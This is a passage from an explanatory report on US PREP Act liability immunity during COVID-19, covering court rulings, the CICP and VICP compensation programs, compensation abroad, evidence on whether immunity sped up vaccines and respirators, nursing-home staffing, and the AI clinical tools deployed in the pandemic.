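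The North Carolina Supreme Court set another limit in 2025, in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*, after a school clinic vaccinated a 14-year-old boy without his mother's consent. The court held that the Act covers only the kinds of harm that people sue over in tort, such as physical injury, and let claims under the state constitution continue. Hartz found that reasoning unpersuasive for contract claims. The two decisions concern different kinds of claim but rest on conflicting readings of the word "loss", and the US Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the conflict.

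The shield can defeat a plaintiff's claim even when it doesn't cover one of the products involved. *4th Circ. Affirms CVS Win In Vaccine Injury Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that a woman blamed her chronic nerve damage on a CVS pharmacy's improper injection of two vaccines. The Act shielded CVS for only one of the shots, but she lost the whole case because it was unclear which one had hurt her.

### How the COVID-19 shield ends

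On June 30, 2026, HHS announced that it would end the declarations behind the COVID-19 emergency use authorizations. Medical devices will lose this legal basis first, on December 26, 2026, and drugs and biological products will follow about six months later, on June 29, 2027 (Goodwin, *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2026). HHS said that approved treatments are now widely available and that the delay gives companies time to seek ordinary approval. The device notice covers tests, respirators and other equipment (Rural Health Information Hub, *Public Inspection*, 2026).

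Some press reports treated this as the end of the liability shield. That is wrong, as Kyrylenko (2026), in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*, recognized at the time. The immunity comes from the separate PREP Act declaration, which HHS extended in December 2024. Its end dates depend on the product and how it reaches patients:

| COVID-19 product | When the immunity ends |
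|---|---|
| Products supplied under federal contracts or other federal agreements | December 31, 2029 |
| Licensed COVID-19 vaccines, and approved or cleared tests and other devices | December 31, 2029 |
| Products with an emergency use authorization | December 31, 2029, but only for use under the authorization |
| Approved drugs outside federal agreements | When the declared emergency ends, or on December 31, 2029, if that comes first |

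HHS extended protection for 12 months after these dates so that manufacturers can take back unused products and others can wind down their use. Products from the national stockpile stay protected until someone uses them, however late that is.

The June decision changes little for the main COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA had already withdrawn the emergency authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines (*Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products*, 2025), and licensed vaccines have immunity through 2029. A test that never obtains ordinary clearance will lose its authorization in December 2026, and most new uses will then have no basis for immunity. The company will still have immunity for tests that people used before then.

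A drug with an emergency authorization has immunity whether or not an emergency is still in force. If its manufacturer proves that the drug works and wins full approval, as HHS wants, the drug seems to move into the category that has immunity only while an official emergency declaration is in effect. The manufacturer could then lose protection for new sales unless a federal agreement covers the drug. That would give it a reason to delay its application until the authorization is about to expire.

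## What do injured people receive when they cannot sue?

Americans whom the PREP Act bars from suing can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which covers medical bills and lost wages that nobody else pays. By June 2026 it had approved about 2 percent of the claims it had decided. The older National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which covers routine vaccines, has approved half of its claims. It gives people longer to file, requires less proof and pays their lawyers. Several other countries compensate people injured by emergency vaccines and still let them sue in some circumstances.

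### Two programs with different rules

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of HHS, runs both programs. The PREP Act created the CICP, which covers drugs, tests and devices as well as vaccines. The 1986 childhood vaccine law created the VICP, which now covers 16 types of vaccine, including seasonal flu shots for adults.

| | Emergency products (CICP) | Routine vaccines (VICP) |
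|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline | One year after using the product | Usually three years after the first symptom |
| Proof of cause | "Compelling" scientific evidence, or a match with an injury table | More likely than not, or a match with an injury table |
| Who decides | HHS staff and contractors | Special masters, who act as judges in a federal court |
| Lawyers' fees | The claimant pays | The program pays, usually even if the claim fails |
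| Pain and suffering | Nothing | Up to $250,000 |
| Appeal | One internal reconsideration, no court | A federal judge, then an appeals court |
| Funding | Annual appropriations from Congress | A tax on each vaccine dose |

People have one year from the day they use a covered product to file a claim with the CICP, even if they discover the injury later. The immunity does not end after that year, so someone who discovers an injury two years after taking a covered drug is too late for the fund and still cannot sue.

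The programs also differ on proof. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) warns that an injury's timing cannot by itself prove that a product caused it. The VICP, however, presumes that a vaccine caused any injury on its table, such as a shoulder injury from vaccination, if the symptoms began within a set period. People with other conditions can also win compensation if they show that a listed vaccine was the cause (Federal Register, 2026).

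The CICP has injury tables for pandemic flu and smallpox products but none for COVID-19, which accounts for 96 percent of its claims. HRSA began work on a COVID-19 table in February 2022 and planned to propose it in November 2024. The new target is November 2026, according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. HHS does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. HRSA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that reviewers at first had little scientific evidence about injuries from the new products (*Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*). The standard of proof is therefore hardest to meet in the first years after a product appears, which is also when people have to file.

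Within the CICP, a medical reviewer compares the claimant's records with published research, a second reviewer checks the recommendation, and HHS lawyers and managers approve the result without a hearing. A dissatisfied claimant can ask for an outside panel to reconsider but cannot submit new documents. By July 2024, panels had reviewed 392 decisions and sent three back for medical review. The department whose secretary grants the immunity also decides who receives compensation. In the VICP, however, the special masters belong to the US Court of Federal Claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), and the Justice Department represents the government.

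The VICP spent about $64 million on lawyers' fees and costs in fiscal year 2025, compared with $143 million for injured people, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The CICP avoids that expense, but its claimants have to gather medical records and scientific evidence themselves or pay someone to do it. A lawyer would have little reason to work for a share of the award, since awards are usually small.

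Funding affects how quickly each program can respond. The VICP's trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and took in more than it spent that year, according to KFF. The CICP has no such reserve and received its first direct appropriation only in fiscal year 2022. It had four staff members when the pandemic began and then received more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims.

### What the programs have paid

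| | CICP, June 1, 2026 | VICP, August 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 14,760 since 2009 | 30,096 since 1988 |
| Claims decided | 8,004 | 26,670 |
| Found eligible | 149 (1.9% of decided claims) | 13,310 (49.9%) |
| Paid | 90 (1.1%) | 13,283 (49.8%) |
| Median payment | Under $10,000 | No official figure; the average was about $138,000 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Average wait | 24 months for a full review, as of June 2024 | 2 to 3 years |

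The CICP's average payment is misleading. KFF counted 81 payments worth just over $13 million, an average of about $160,000, which is more than the VICP's recent average. But three payments made up roughly three-quarters of the money, and 60 of the 81 were under $10,000. A payment list from HRSA (2025) includes $30.93 for a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 H1N1 flu vaccine. The program pays only what health insurance and other sources leave uncovered, so a well-insured person with a severe illness may receive almost nothing. Fourteen people have proved their injuries and received no money because they had no qualifying expenses.

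Neither program is quick. The 1986 law gave the VICP's special masters a 240-day deadline, discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). But Congress has limited the program to eight special masters, and petitions have roughly tripled since the early 2010s. The CICP decided about 4,500 claims between June 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, it would need another three years to clear the 6,756 still waiting, some of which date from 2021.

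### Does a 2 percent approval rate mean that valid claims fail?

The CICP's approval rate, which critics often cite, cannot show how many people with genuine injuries the program has refused. HRSA denied 3,081 claims because the claimant did not send medical records, 2,673 because they arrived late, and 419 because they did not involve a covered product. These account for 79 percent of all denials, and HRSA did not decide in any of them whether the product had caused the injury. It denied another 1,682 claims because the evidence was insufficient or the injury did not qualify. Among claims that reached a review of the evidence and the injury, the approval rate is 8 percent.

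Many sincere claims will also be mistaken when a government vaccinates most of its population. If 200 million people receive a vaccine, and an unrelated illness strikes one person in 10,000 each year, about 1,700 recipients will develop that illness within a month of vaccination by chance. Each could reasonably suspect the vaccine, but a program that paid only for injuries the vaccine caused would reject all their claims.

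The VICP's higher rate does not measure true injuries either. KFF found that the VICP approved 28 percent of petitions decided in the ten years to 2015 and 77 percent in the following ten, though vaccines did not become more dangerous. The program dismissed thousands of autism claims in 2011 and 2012, after finding no evidence that vaccines cause autism, and in 2017 HHS added shoulder injuries to the table. About 60 percent of the VICP's awards come from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

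The figures do support the narrower criticism that the CICP rejects many claims on procedural grounds before anyone considers their merits. Denials for missing records rose from 500 in June 2024 to 3,081 two years later, and these denials made up 57 percent of HRSA's decisions in that time. Claimants have 60 days to answer a request for documents, which may come years after they applied. Some of the claimants denied this way probably gave up, and some may never have had a case, but a lawyer would have collected the records for others.

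Flu vaccines offer a rough comparison. HRSA has decided 597 CICP claims that did not concern COVID-19, many of them about the 2009 H1N1 vaccine, and approved 40, or 7 percent. Manufacturers made that vaccine much as they make seasonal flu vaccines, yet 86 percent of the VICP's decided flu petitions since 2006 have succeeded. Part of the gap comes from shoulder injuries, and part from lawyers who screen out weak cases before filing. Even so, its size suggests that a person's chance of compensation depends heavily on which program covers the vaccine.

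### Critics, defenders and bills in Congress

Maglio (2026), in *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries*, argues that the PREP Act gives injured people "no real remedy". Altom Maglio is a trial lawyer, and lawyers would earn fees on any claims that moved to the VICP, but several federal appeals courts have also questioned whether the CICP is an adequate substitute for a lawsuit. Maglio proposes moving COVID-19 vaccines into the VICP, which would require the health secretary to add them to the injury table and Congress to tax each dose. He prefers this to sending everyone back to court, because the government's role in developing and distributing the products would give defendants strong arguments even without immunity.

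Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 14, 2026. *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), from Doggett's office, says the bill would let people with COVID-19 vaccine claims use the VICP, extend its filing deadline from three years to five, raise the vaccine tax, and require at least ten special masters. Smucker's office adds that the $250,000 cap would rise to $600,000. The sponsors describe the transfer as one for pending claims, which might leave out people whose COVID-19 claims HRSA has already denied (7,298 claims). An earlier version did not advance.

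Other members of Congress want to remove the shield. The New American's *Reps. Massie and Gosar Target PREP Act's Liability Shield for Pandemic Products* describes the PREP Repeal Act, which Representatives Thomas Massie and Paul Gosar introduced in July 2025. The bill would abolish both the immunity and the CICP, for past injuries as well as future ones. People who could prove negligence or a defect would gain the right to sue. People hurt by a rare side effect of a carefully made vaccine could be worse off, because they might have no case in court and could no longer claim from the fund.

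Two other bills, from Senator Rand Paul and Gosar, would let people choose between suing a vaccine manufacturer and applying to the VICP. The Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), which supports both, says that Gosar's would also remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act. Both bills would keep a no-fault option, at least for vaccines the VICP covers.

Most defenders of the present system have concentrated on the VICP, which health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has accused of corruption and wants to expand to more conditions. George Washington University's school of public health argues that the VICP has kept vaccines available for four decades by tying payment to evidence that a vaccine caused the injury. It warns that many unjustified claims would delay families with strong ones and eventually reduce the supply of vaccines. Concerns about supply also apply to emergency products, since manufacturers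 refused to release the swine flu vaccine in 1976 without protection. But those concerns justify the immunity, not the CICP's one-year deadline or its lack of legal help. Congress could extend the deadline and provide legal help without exposing any manufacturer to a lawsuit. The case for requiring evidence of cause is also weaker for emergency products, because researchers have had less time to study their side effects.

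### Compensation in other countries

According to University of Oxford research that GAO cites, 38 countries besides the United States had programs in 2024 that paid for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, and nine had created theirs during the pandemic. Sweden's program dates from 1978. Drug suppliers jointly own an insurer that investigates injuries from nearly every medicine sold there. Claimants have ten years to apply, can receive money for pain and suffering, and can authorize the insurer to collect their medical records. Sweden had also arranged in advance to hire extra medical reviewers, so its decisions took no longer than usual when COVID-19 claims arrived.

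The United Kingdom makes a single flat payment under the Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979. The payment was £120,000 throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. Claimants must show that the vaccine probably caused their disability and that they are at least 60 percent disabled. They can appeal to a tribunal, and taking the payment does not stop them from suing.

COVAX ran a no-fault fund for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It covers vaccines that COVAX supplied through June 2023 and accepts claims until June 30, 2027. According to GAO, the fund pays a fixed sum for death or permanent injury, plus a daily amount for up to 60 days in the hospital. Payments depend partly on the local cost of living, so the same injury brings a smaller payment in a poorer country. People can apply without giving up their right to sue, but accepting the money settles their claims in full.

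### Indemnities and European emergency rules

Governments also protected vaccine suppliers through purchase contracts. COVAX required participating governments to indemnify manufacturers before it delivered doses, and the European Commission's contracts committed EU member states to cover certain claims against the companies. A large group of injuries could have been a serious expense for a poor country. The COVAX fund reduced that risk by offering injured people an easier route to compensation than a lawsuit.

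European law also provides partial immunity. When an EU country temporarily allows an unauthorized medicine in response to an epidemic or a chemical or nuclear threat, manufacturers and health professionals are not liable for the consequences if the authorities recommended or required its use. This protection does not cover claims that the product was defective. The UK kept the same arrangement in its Human Medicines Regulations, which it used to authorize the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. A British patient cannot sue over the decision to use a vaccine that had not completed the normal approval process, but can sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 if the vaccine was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

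That right is weaker than it sounds. A court may find that a rare side effect was not a defect if the leaflet disclosed it, and the manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the problem with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both issues are likely to arise with a new vaccine. Dozens of people have nevertheless sued AstraZeneca in London under the 1987 Act over a rare clotting disorder. Because the British government agreed to indemnify the company, taxpayers would probably pay any damages.

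## Did liability shields speed products up, and what testing was lost?

Protection from lawsuits sped up supply most clearly in March 2020, when 3M began sending hospitals several times as many respirators as before. It did much less to speed up the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived quickly mainly because of earlier research, overlapping trials, public money and emergency authorization. Unreliable antibody tests reached Americans in spring 2020 because the FDA let companies sell them without review. The best evidence that weaker liability caused harm comes from nursing homes, where nursing assistants worked fewer hours in states that protected the homes from lawsuits.

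### How the COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly

The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists in China shared the virus's genetic sequence. A new vaccine can normally take a decade or more, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12, 2020 | Researchers worldwide gain access to the virus's genetic sequence |
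| January 13 | Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine |
| March 10 | The health secretary issues the PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| May 15 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine program |
| July 27 | Pfizer and Moderna begin their phase 3 trials |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine |
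| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
| February 27, 2021 | The FDA authorizes the vaccine from Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson |

Phase 3 trials, the large final studies of whether a vaccine works, enrolled about 43,500 people for Pfizer's vaccine, about 30,400 for Moderna's and about 44,000 for Janssen's. Half the volunteers in each trial received a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, and 162 of them had received the placebo, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that companies submitted more efficacy data than is typical for vaccines. The pandemic helped them collect that data, because a trial of a rare disease might take years to record 170 cases.

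Some of the time saved came from research done before 2020. Studies of the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS had shown which viral protein a vaccine should target. Moderna had a method, messenger RNA, that let it design a vaccine from the genetic sequence alone. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports 63 days between the final design and the first injection.

Companies then overlapped steps they usually take in order. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 data for three weeks before moving on, instead of the usual six months. At least three of the six companies in the federal program began human trials before completing certain animal studies.

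Overlapping is expensive, because a company may pay for a large trial and a factory and then learn its vaccine doesn't work. The federal government took on much of that risk. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) puts federal awards to the six companies at $12.8 billion between March and November 2020, for development and an initial 600 million doses. Pfizer was the only one of the six that took no federal money for development, but it had a contract to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Its vaccine was the first to win authorization, which suggests that a large company could manage without development grants if it had a guaranteed buyer.

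Emergency authorization shortened the last step. An ordinary application usually includes at least six months of safety data after the final dose, but the first two authorizations relied on a median of two months. The emergency route made Pfizer's vaccine available about eight months before its full approval on August 23, 2021.

Immunity cannot explain much of the early progress. Moderna settled its vaccine's design eight weeks before the PREP Act declaration, and the first volunteer received the vaccine the day before the declaration appeared in the Federal Register. The companies may have counted on getting protection, since the Act was already 14 years old. But drug companies run very large vaccine trials without an emergency shield, as Merck did in the early 2000s when it tested a rotavirus vaccine in about 70,000 infants.

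Protection mattered more once companies had doses to deliver. As in 1976, they were reluctant to supply a new vaccine to a whole population while they could be sued, and they asked governments around the world for legal protection. Pfizer had tested its vaccine on thousands of volunteers in Argentina, but a 2020 Argentine law offered vaccine companies protection except in cases of negligence. Pfizer objected and the talks stalled. In July 2021 the government removed the exception for negligence by decree, and later that month announced a contract with Pfizer. Richer countries had bought most of the early doses, so Argentina might have waited for months anyway. Still, the dispute shows that a company could hold back an authorized product over liability.

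Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States, although its law still let patients sue over a defective vaccine. This suggests that an indemnity could have achieved much the same speed as the PREP Act's broader immunity, though no study appears to have measured how many weeks that immunity saved.

### Industrial respirators in March 2020

Respirators are the clearest case for immunity. An N95 respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters at least 95 percent of airborne particles. Most American N95s went to construction sites and factories. Hospitals used medical versions, which also resist fluid splashes and which the FDA regulates as medical devices. In early 2020, 3M was sending health workers only about 5 million of the 35 million N95s it made in the United States each month.

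On March 2 the FDA authorized many industrial N95s for hospital use. Three days later 3M's chief executive, Michael Roman, privately warned Vice President Mike Pence that the risk of lawsuits would still hinder distribution, according to The Washington Post's *Inside America's mask crunch* (2020). 3M had some reason to worry, because people who said they had breathed in asbestos or coal dust had already sued it. The industry had lobbied for protection from lawsuits since at least 2006, when six companies told President George W. Bush that without it they could not raise production enough in an emergency.

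The health secretary issued the PREP Act declaration on March 10. The next day, the FDA said that it regarded the industrial respirators as medical devices and therefore eligible for immunity (Sigel, 2020, *White House and Congress Use Liability Immunity to Address the Shortage*). This nominally shielded 3M from liability, but manufacturers worried that a court might reject the FDA's interpretation, and they wanted the protection in a statute.

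House Democrats had already cut the industry's wording from one relief bill. Representative Frank Pallone thought that wording gave companies indefinite protection, but he accepted a narrower version with an end date. President Donald Trump signed that version on March 18 as section 6005 of the Families First Coronavirus Response Act. It made the authorized respirators covered countermeasures when people used them against COVID-19 between January 27, 2020, and October 1, 2024. On March 27 the CARES Act undid the compromise by extending the protection to more types of respirator and to future public health emergencies, and the Department of Health and Human Services (2020) amended its declaration to match.

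Supply changed almost at once. In the two weeks before the March 18 law, 3M shipped 1.35 million industrial respirators to health care customers. On March 22, Roman said more than 500,000 were on their way to New York and Seattle. By early April, the company was on track to send health workers at least 31 million a month, about 26 million more than before.

Higher production accounts for little of that increase. According to 3M's *US Public Policy* page, the company's American factories made 22 million N95s a month before the pandemic, 33 million in February and 35 million in March. Most of that growth therefore came before the law, and hospitals' extra masks were mainly ones that would otherwise have gone to industry. Output later reached 95 million a month, but 3M attributes that rise to new production lines, which the government partly funded.

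The FDA's authorization was necessary but alone produced only a small flow of masks. If the March 18 law caused the entire later increase, the 16 days between the two decisions kept roughly 14 million respirators from hospitals, which is an upper limit. In the same weeks, hospital demand was rising steeply, the White House was publicly pressing 3M, and on March 21 the government awarded contracts for about 600 million N95s over 18 months. 3M also had reason to credit a law it had sought for years, and its main rivals did not publish figures that would allow a comparison. Even so, the abrupt increase is hard to explain without the law, and 3M said its shipments rose once it had protection.

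The shield could redirect masks that factories already made, but only new machinery could make up the rest of the shortage. 3M and half a dozen smaller companies were making about 50 million N95s a month, while HHS estimated that health workers would need 300 million, according to KFF Health News' *The Mask Industry Was Denied A Liability Waiver For Years*.

Hospitals gave up little testing in return, because the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had already approved the industrial models. The main missing test was for splash resistance. The FDA took a greater risk on April 3, when it authorized masks from China that lacked the institute's approval. After many of those masks failed filtration tests, the agency cut the number of authorized Chinese manufacturers from about 80 to 14 on May 7.

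### What economists have measured

Economists have studied how liability affects new medical products over periods of years. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein compared diseases affected by three policies meant to increase vaccination with diseases the policies did not affect. She reported that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines.

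Supporters of liability protection can cite this result, but only one of the three policies, the compensation fund that Congress created in 1986, came with limits on lawsuits. Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D* describes the other two, the CDC's 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and Medicare's 1993 decision to cover a vaccine for older people. The 2.5-fold figure combines all three, so it does not show what legal protection achieved by itself. For 2020, it is better evidence that companies respond to a larger market. Finkelstein also judged that the extra research on several diseases was socially wasteful, though small.

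*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) isolates the effect of lawsuits more closely. In the 1980s DuPont sold small amounts of Teflon to a company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases at great expense, and several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting fell by about a third relative to patenting of other medical devices after this shock, while patenting of the polymers used in implants showed no significant change. In 1998 Congress responded with a law that protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits but left the implant makers liable.

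DuPont's position resembled 3M's in March 2020. Each company earned most of its money elsewhere, so a small medical market added little profit but brought a risk of ruinous legal costs. A supplier in that position may reasonably stop selling to the market even if it expects to win in court. Pfizer faced a different choice because it had a guaranteed sale worth nearly $2 billion. The implant study therefore supports liability protection more strongly for companies that divert an existing product to emergency use than for companies that develop a new one for a large government order.

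In a second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) matched lawsuits with new products at leading medical device companies. They found that companies introduced fewer new devices in the categories that attracted lawsuits, even companies that had not been sued. The companies did not patent less, and the decline did not spread to other categories. Lawsuits thus seem to affect whether companies sell a device more than whether they invent one. If that holds in a crisis, immunity would mainly speed the release of finished products, as it seems to have done with respirators.

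None of these studies examined an emergency, when demand rises within days and governments may buy the whole supply. They also counted products or patents without judging their quality. Some of the devices that companies decided not to sell may have been dangerous, in which case the lawsuits prevented harm.

### Weaker review and weaker liability

During the pandemic, governments loosened checks on products and services before use and limited lawsuits afterward. They combined these changes in different ways, which makes it possible to separate some of their effects.

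| Case | Checks before or during use | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Full-size trials with shorter follow-up | Almost all barred |
| Industrial N95s | Existing workplace approval, without the splash test | Almost all barred |
| Antibody tests, March to May 2020 | No FDA review needed before sale | Apparently still allowed |
| Hydroxychloroquine | FDA authorization on weak evidence | Almost all barred |
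| Nursing homes | Federal rules relaxed in every state | Restricted in most states |

The vaccines skipped less testing than their speed might suggest. The FDA could legally have authorized a vaccine that "may be effective", but it asked for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results. The companies had immunity throughout, so the FDA's demands, rather than fear of lawsuits, set the minimum amount of testing. The main losses were several months of follow-up and some research on doses. One company told GAO it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one with the best chance of working, even though it might be higher than necessary.

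Longer trials would probably not have caught the rarest side effects. On April 13, 2021, federal agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a severe type of blood clot among roughly 7 million doses. At that rate, there would have been about a 2 percent chance of seeing even one case among the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in its phase 3 trial. Regulators found the problem by monitoring patients after authorization.

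Antibody tests are blood tests that look for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA said that companies could sell them without an emergency authorization if they checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated on the label that the agency had not reviewed them. By the end of April more than 150 commercial manufacturers had done so. Some tests performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved theirs. On May 4 the agency gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization. It also required tests to detect at least 90 percent of past infections and give a negative result to at least 95 percent of people who had never had the virus.

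Even a test that met these standards could mislead many people. In a town of 1,000 where 50 people have had COVID-19, the test would correctly identify 45 of them but would also give a positive result to about 48 of the 950 who had not been infected. More than half of the people who tested positive, and so might think they were immune, would never have been infected. A test with 80 percent accuracy on uninfected people would wrongly label 190 of them. Two FDA officials who had overseen the policy, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later wrote that it had been flawed.

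The harm came from weaker review. Tests without an authorization seem to have fallen outside the PREP Act, so buyers could in principle sue, but that threat did not keep bad tests off the market. Few people would have sued over a cheap test, and few could have proved that a false result led to their infection. Lawsuits do the least to make companies careful when each customer's loss is small or hard to trace.

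The FDA had approved hydroxychloroquine for malaria and other conditions long before the pandemic. On March 28, 2020, the agency authorized it and the related drug chloroquine for hospitalized COVID-19 patients. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021), the purpose was to allow distribution of drugs that companies had donated to the national stockpile. The evidence was mostly laboratory work and small studies without proper comparison groups.

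In June a large British trial found that the drug did not save lives. In the final results, 27 percent of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those who had usual care, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days, because the drugs were unlikely to work and could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

The authorization also made the drugs eligible for PREP Act immunity, but this probably added little to the damage. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for unapproved uses, and following an FDA authorization would have given them a strong defense against negligence claims. A stricter evidence requirement would have prevented the mistake more directly than the threat of lawsuits.

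Early access can also make it harder to learn whether a treatment works. According to the National Academies, a program that gave COVID-19 patients blood plasma from recovered people made it harder to enroll patients in the trials needed to test the treatment. Patients who can get a treatment outside a trial have less reason to join one, where they might receive a placebo.

The PREP Act can weaken review as well as liability, because a declaration under it overrides conflicting state rules. In October 2020, Nevada health officials tried to stop nursing homes from using federally authorized rapid tests after rechecks showed that many positive results were false. A false positive could send a healthy resident into a ward of infected people. Federal officials replied that the PREP Act overrode the state's order, and Nevada withdrew it. They had a reasonable scientific argument, since even accurate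 tests produce many false positives where few people have the disease, but the Act let them settle the matter without answering Nevada's evidence.

### Nursing homes with immunity

Nursing homes offer the most direct test of whether protection from lawsuits makes people less careful. *State Adoption of Nursing Home Immunity From Legal Liability* (Nadash, Miller and colleagues, 2021) counted 28 states that had given nursing homes some legal immunity related to COVID-19. A later study counted about 43, but it covered a longer period and may have included more kinds of legal protection.

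That study, by Jill Horwitz, David Zingmond and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity*, it used payroll records from 13,205 homes between January 2018 and March 2023 to compare staffing changes in the 11,382 homes that received immunity with those in the 1,823 that did not. This difference-in-differences design removes influences that affected both groups equally. For example, federal regulators had suspended routine inspections and relaxed training rules for nursing assistants nationwide, so those changes should not distort the comparison.

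Nursing homes with immunity used 2.5 percent less staff time, or nearly eight hours a day in an average home, which is 5.2 minutes per resident. Nearly all of the reduction was in the hours of nursing assistants, who provide most of the direct care, while registered nurses' hours stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that administrators who had less to fear from lawsuits made less effort to find replacements during a severe and expensive staff shortage.

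The result is consistent with moral hazard but does not prove it. States chose whether to grant immunity, and Nadash and colleagues found that unemployment and political ideology helped predict which ones did. If those states also lost low-paid workers faster for other reasons, those losses would be wrongly attributed to immunity. Staff time per resident fell by only 1.2 percent, so part of the larger figure may reflect homes having fewer residents.

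The study also did not measure deaths or illness. Zingmond said in UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities* that the data did not allow the team to measure quality of care directly. *Covid in the Nursing Homes* found that infections and deaths depended mainly on how widely the virus was spreading nearby, and that homes with higher federal quality ratings did not protect residents better. Lower staffing may therefore have had little effect on COVID-19 deaths. It could still have harmed residents in other ways, since nursing assistants help them eat, wash and move. Zingmond's team also acknowledges evidence that lawsuits do not seem to improve care, according to HealthExec's *Connection uncovered between liability protections and downsizing decisions*. The threat of a lawsuit may influence managers more than actual lawsuits do.

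Some nursing homes used the new immunity laws after regulators had already found fault with their care. KFF Health News' *Nursing Homes Wield Pandemic Immunity Laws To Duck Wrongful Death Suits* reports that they included a New Jersey home where authorities had found 17 bodies in a makeshift morgue in April 2020. In Iowa, the sons of Jack Rose sued a nursing home after he died of COVID-19. According to Health Law Weekly's *Iowa Supreme Court Rejects COVID Wrongful Death Action Against Nursing Home* (2026), the state's supreme court ruled against them on January 22, 2026, because they had not shown that the home's failure to follow federal infection-control recommendations was reckless or willful, as the state's immunity law required.

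## What happened when AI tools were rushed into use during COVID-19?

Hospitals, governments and companies used at least 66 AI tools to diagnose, monitor or sort people with possible COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Researchers found no public evidence of how well 24 of them worked, and no randomized trial of whether any of them improved patients' health. These tools are the nearest thing to a direct test of fast-tracked AI in a crisis. But most read scans or calculated risk scores, and only one is known to have used a large language model, so their error rates show little about what the systems of 2026 can do. The way hospitals chose and checked the tools is probably a better guide to the next emergency.

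### Sixty-six tools

In *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* (2022), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Mann, Berdahl and colleagues searched journals, news reports, trial records and FDA documents to count the AI tools that clinicians or patients had actually used. Earlier reviews had examined hundreds of COVID-19 models in academic papers, found flaws in all of them and recommended that doctors use none, but had not covered which models had reached patients.

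The largest group, 20 tools, examined chest X-rays or CT scans. Twelve were symptom checkers, mostly websites, that estimated people's risk of infection or told them when to seek care. Nine monitored patients for signs of getting worse, eight estimated how likely someone was to be infected, and five predicted who would become severely ill. The other 12 had various uses, such as checking the position of a breathing tube.

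Hospitals and other users first deployed 27 of the 66 tools against COVID-19 between January and March 2020, and 16 more in the next three months. Seventeen of the 66 were existing products that needed no changes, and another 17 were adapted from older ones. Three of the 12 tools in China had each handled more than 100,000 patients or scans, and Britain's National Health Service used a model of disease severity nationwide. It is unclear how many of the 66 had legal immunity, but no law written for AI suppliers encouraged their release. Fear of lawsuits therefore does not seem to have been a major obstacle, although the review could not count tools that companies held back.

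By December 2021, four of the tools had FDA emergency use authorizations. Another 11 had 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. One had De Novo clearance, a route for new types of device. Thirty-one of the tools were in use in the United States, so at least 15 were used there without FDA clearance or authorization. Some may not have needed it, since the FDA did not intend to regulate certain triage software during the pandemic.

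Mann and colleagues found 90 studies, which covered 42 of the tools. People affiliated with the developers wrote 60 of the studies, and all but one supported the tool. Independent researchers wrote the other 30, of which 14 supported the tool, seven were neutral and nine opposed its use. Developer bias may not explain the whole gap, because independent researchers may prefer to study tools they already doubt. Even so, a hospital that relied on a developer's study would have seen much more favorable evidence than one that waited for an independent test. Only ten tools had support from an independent, peer-reviewed study.

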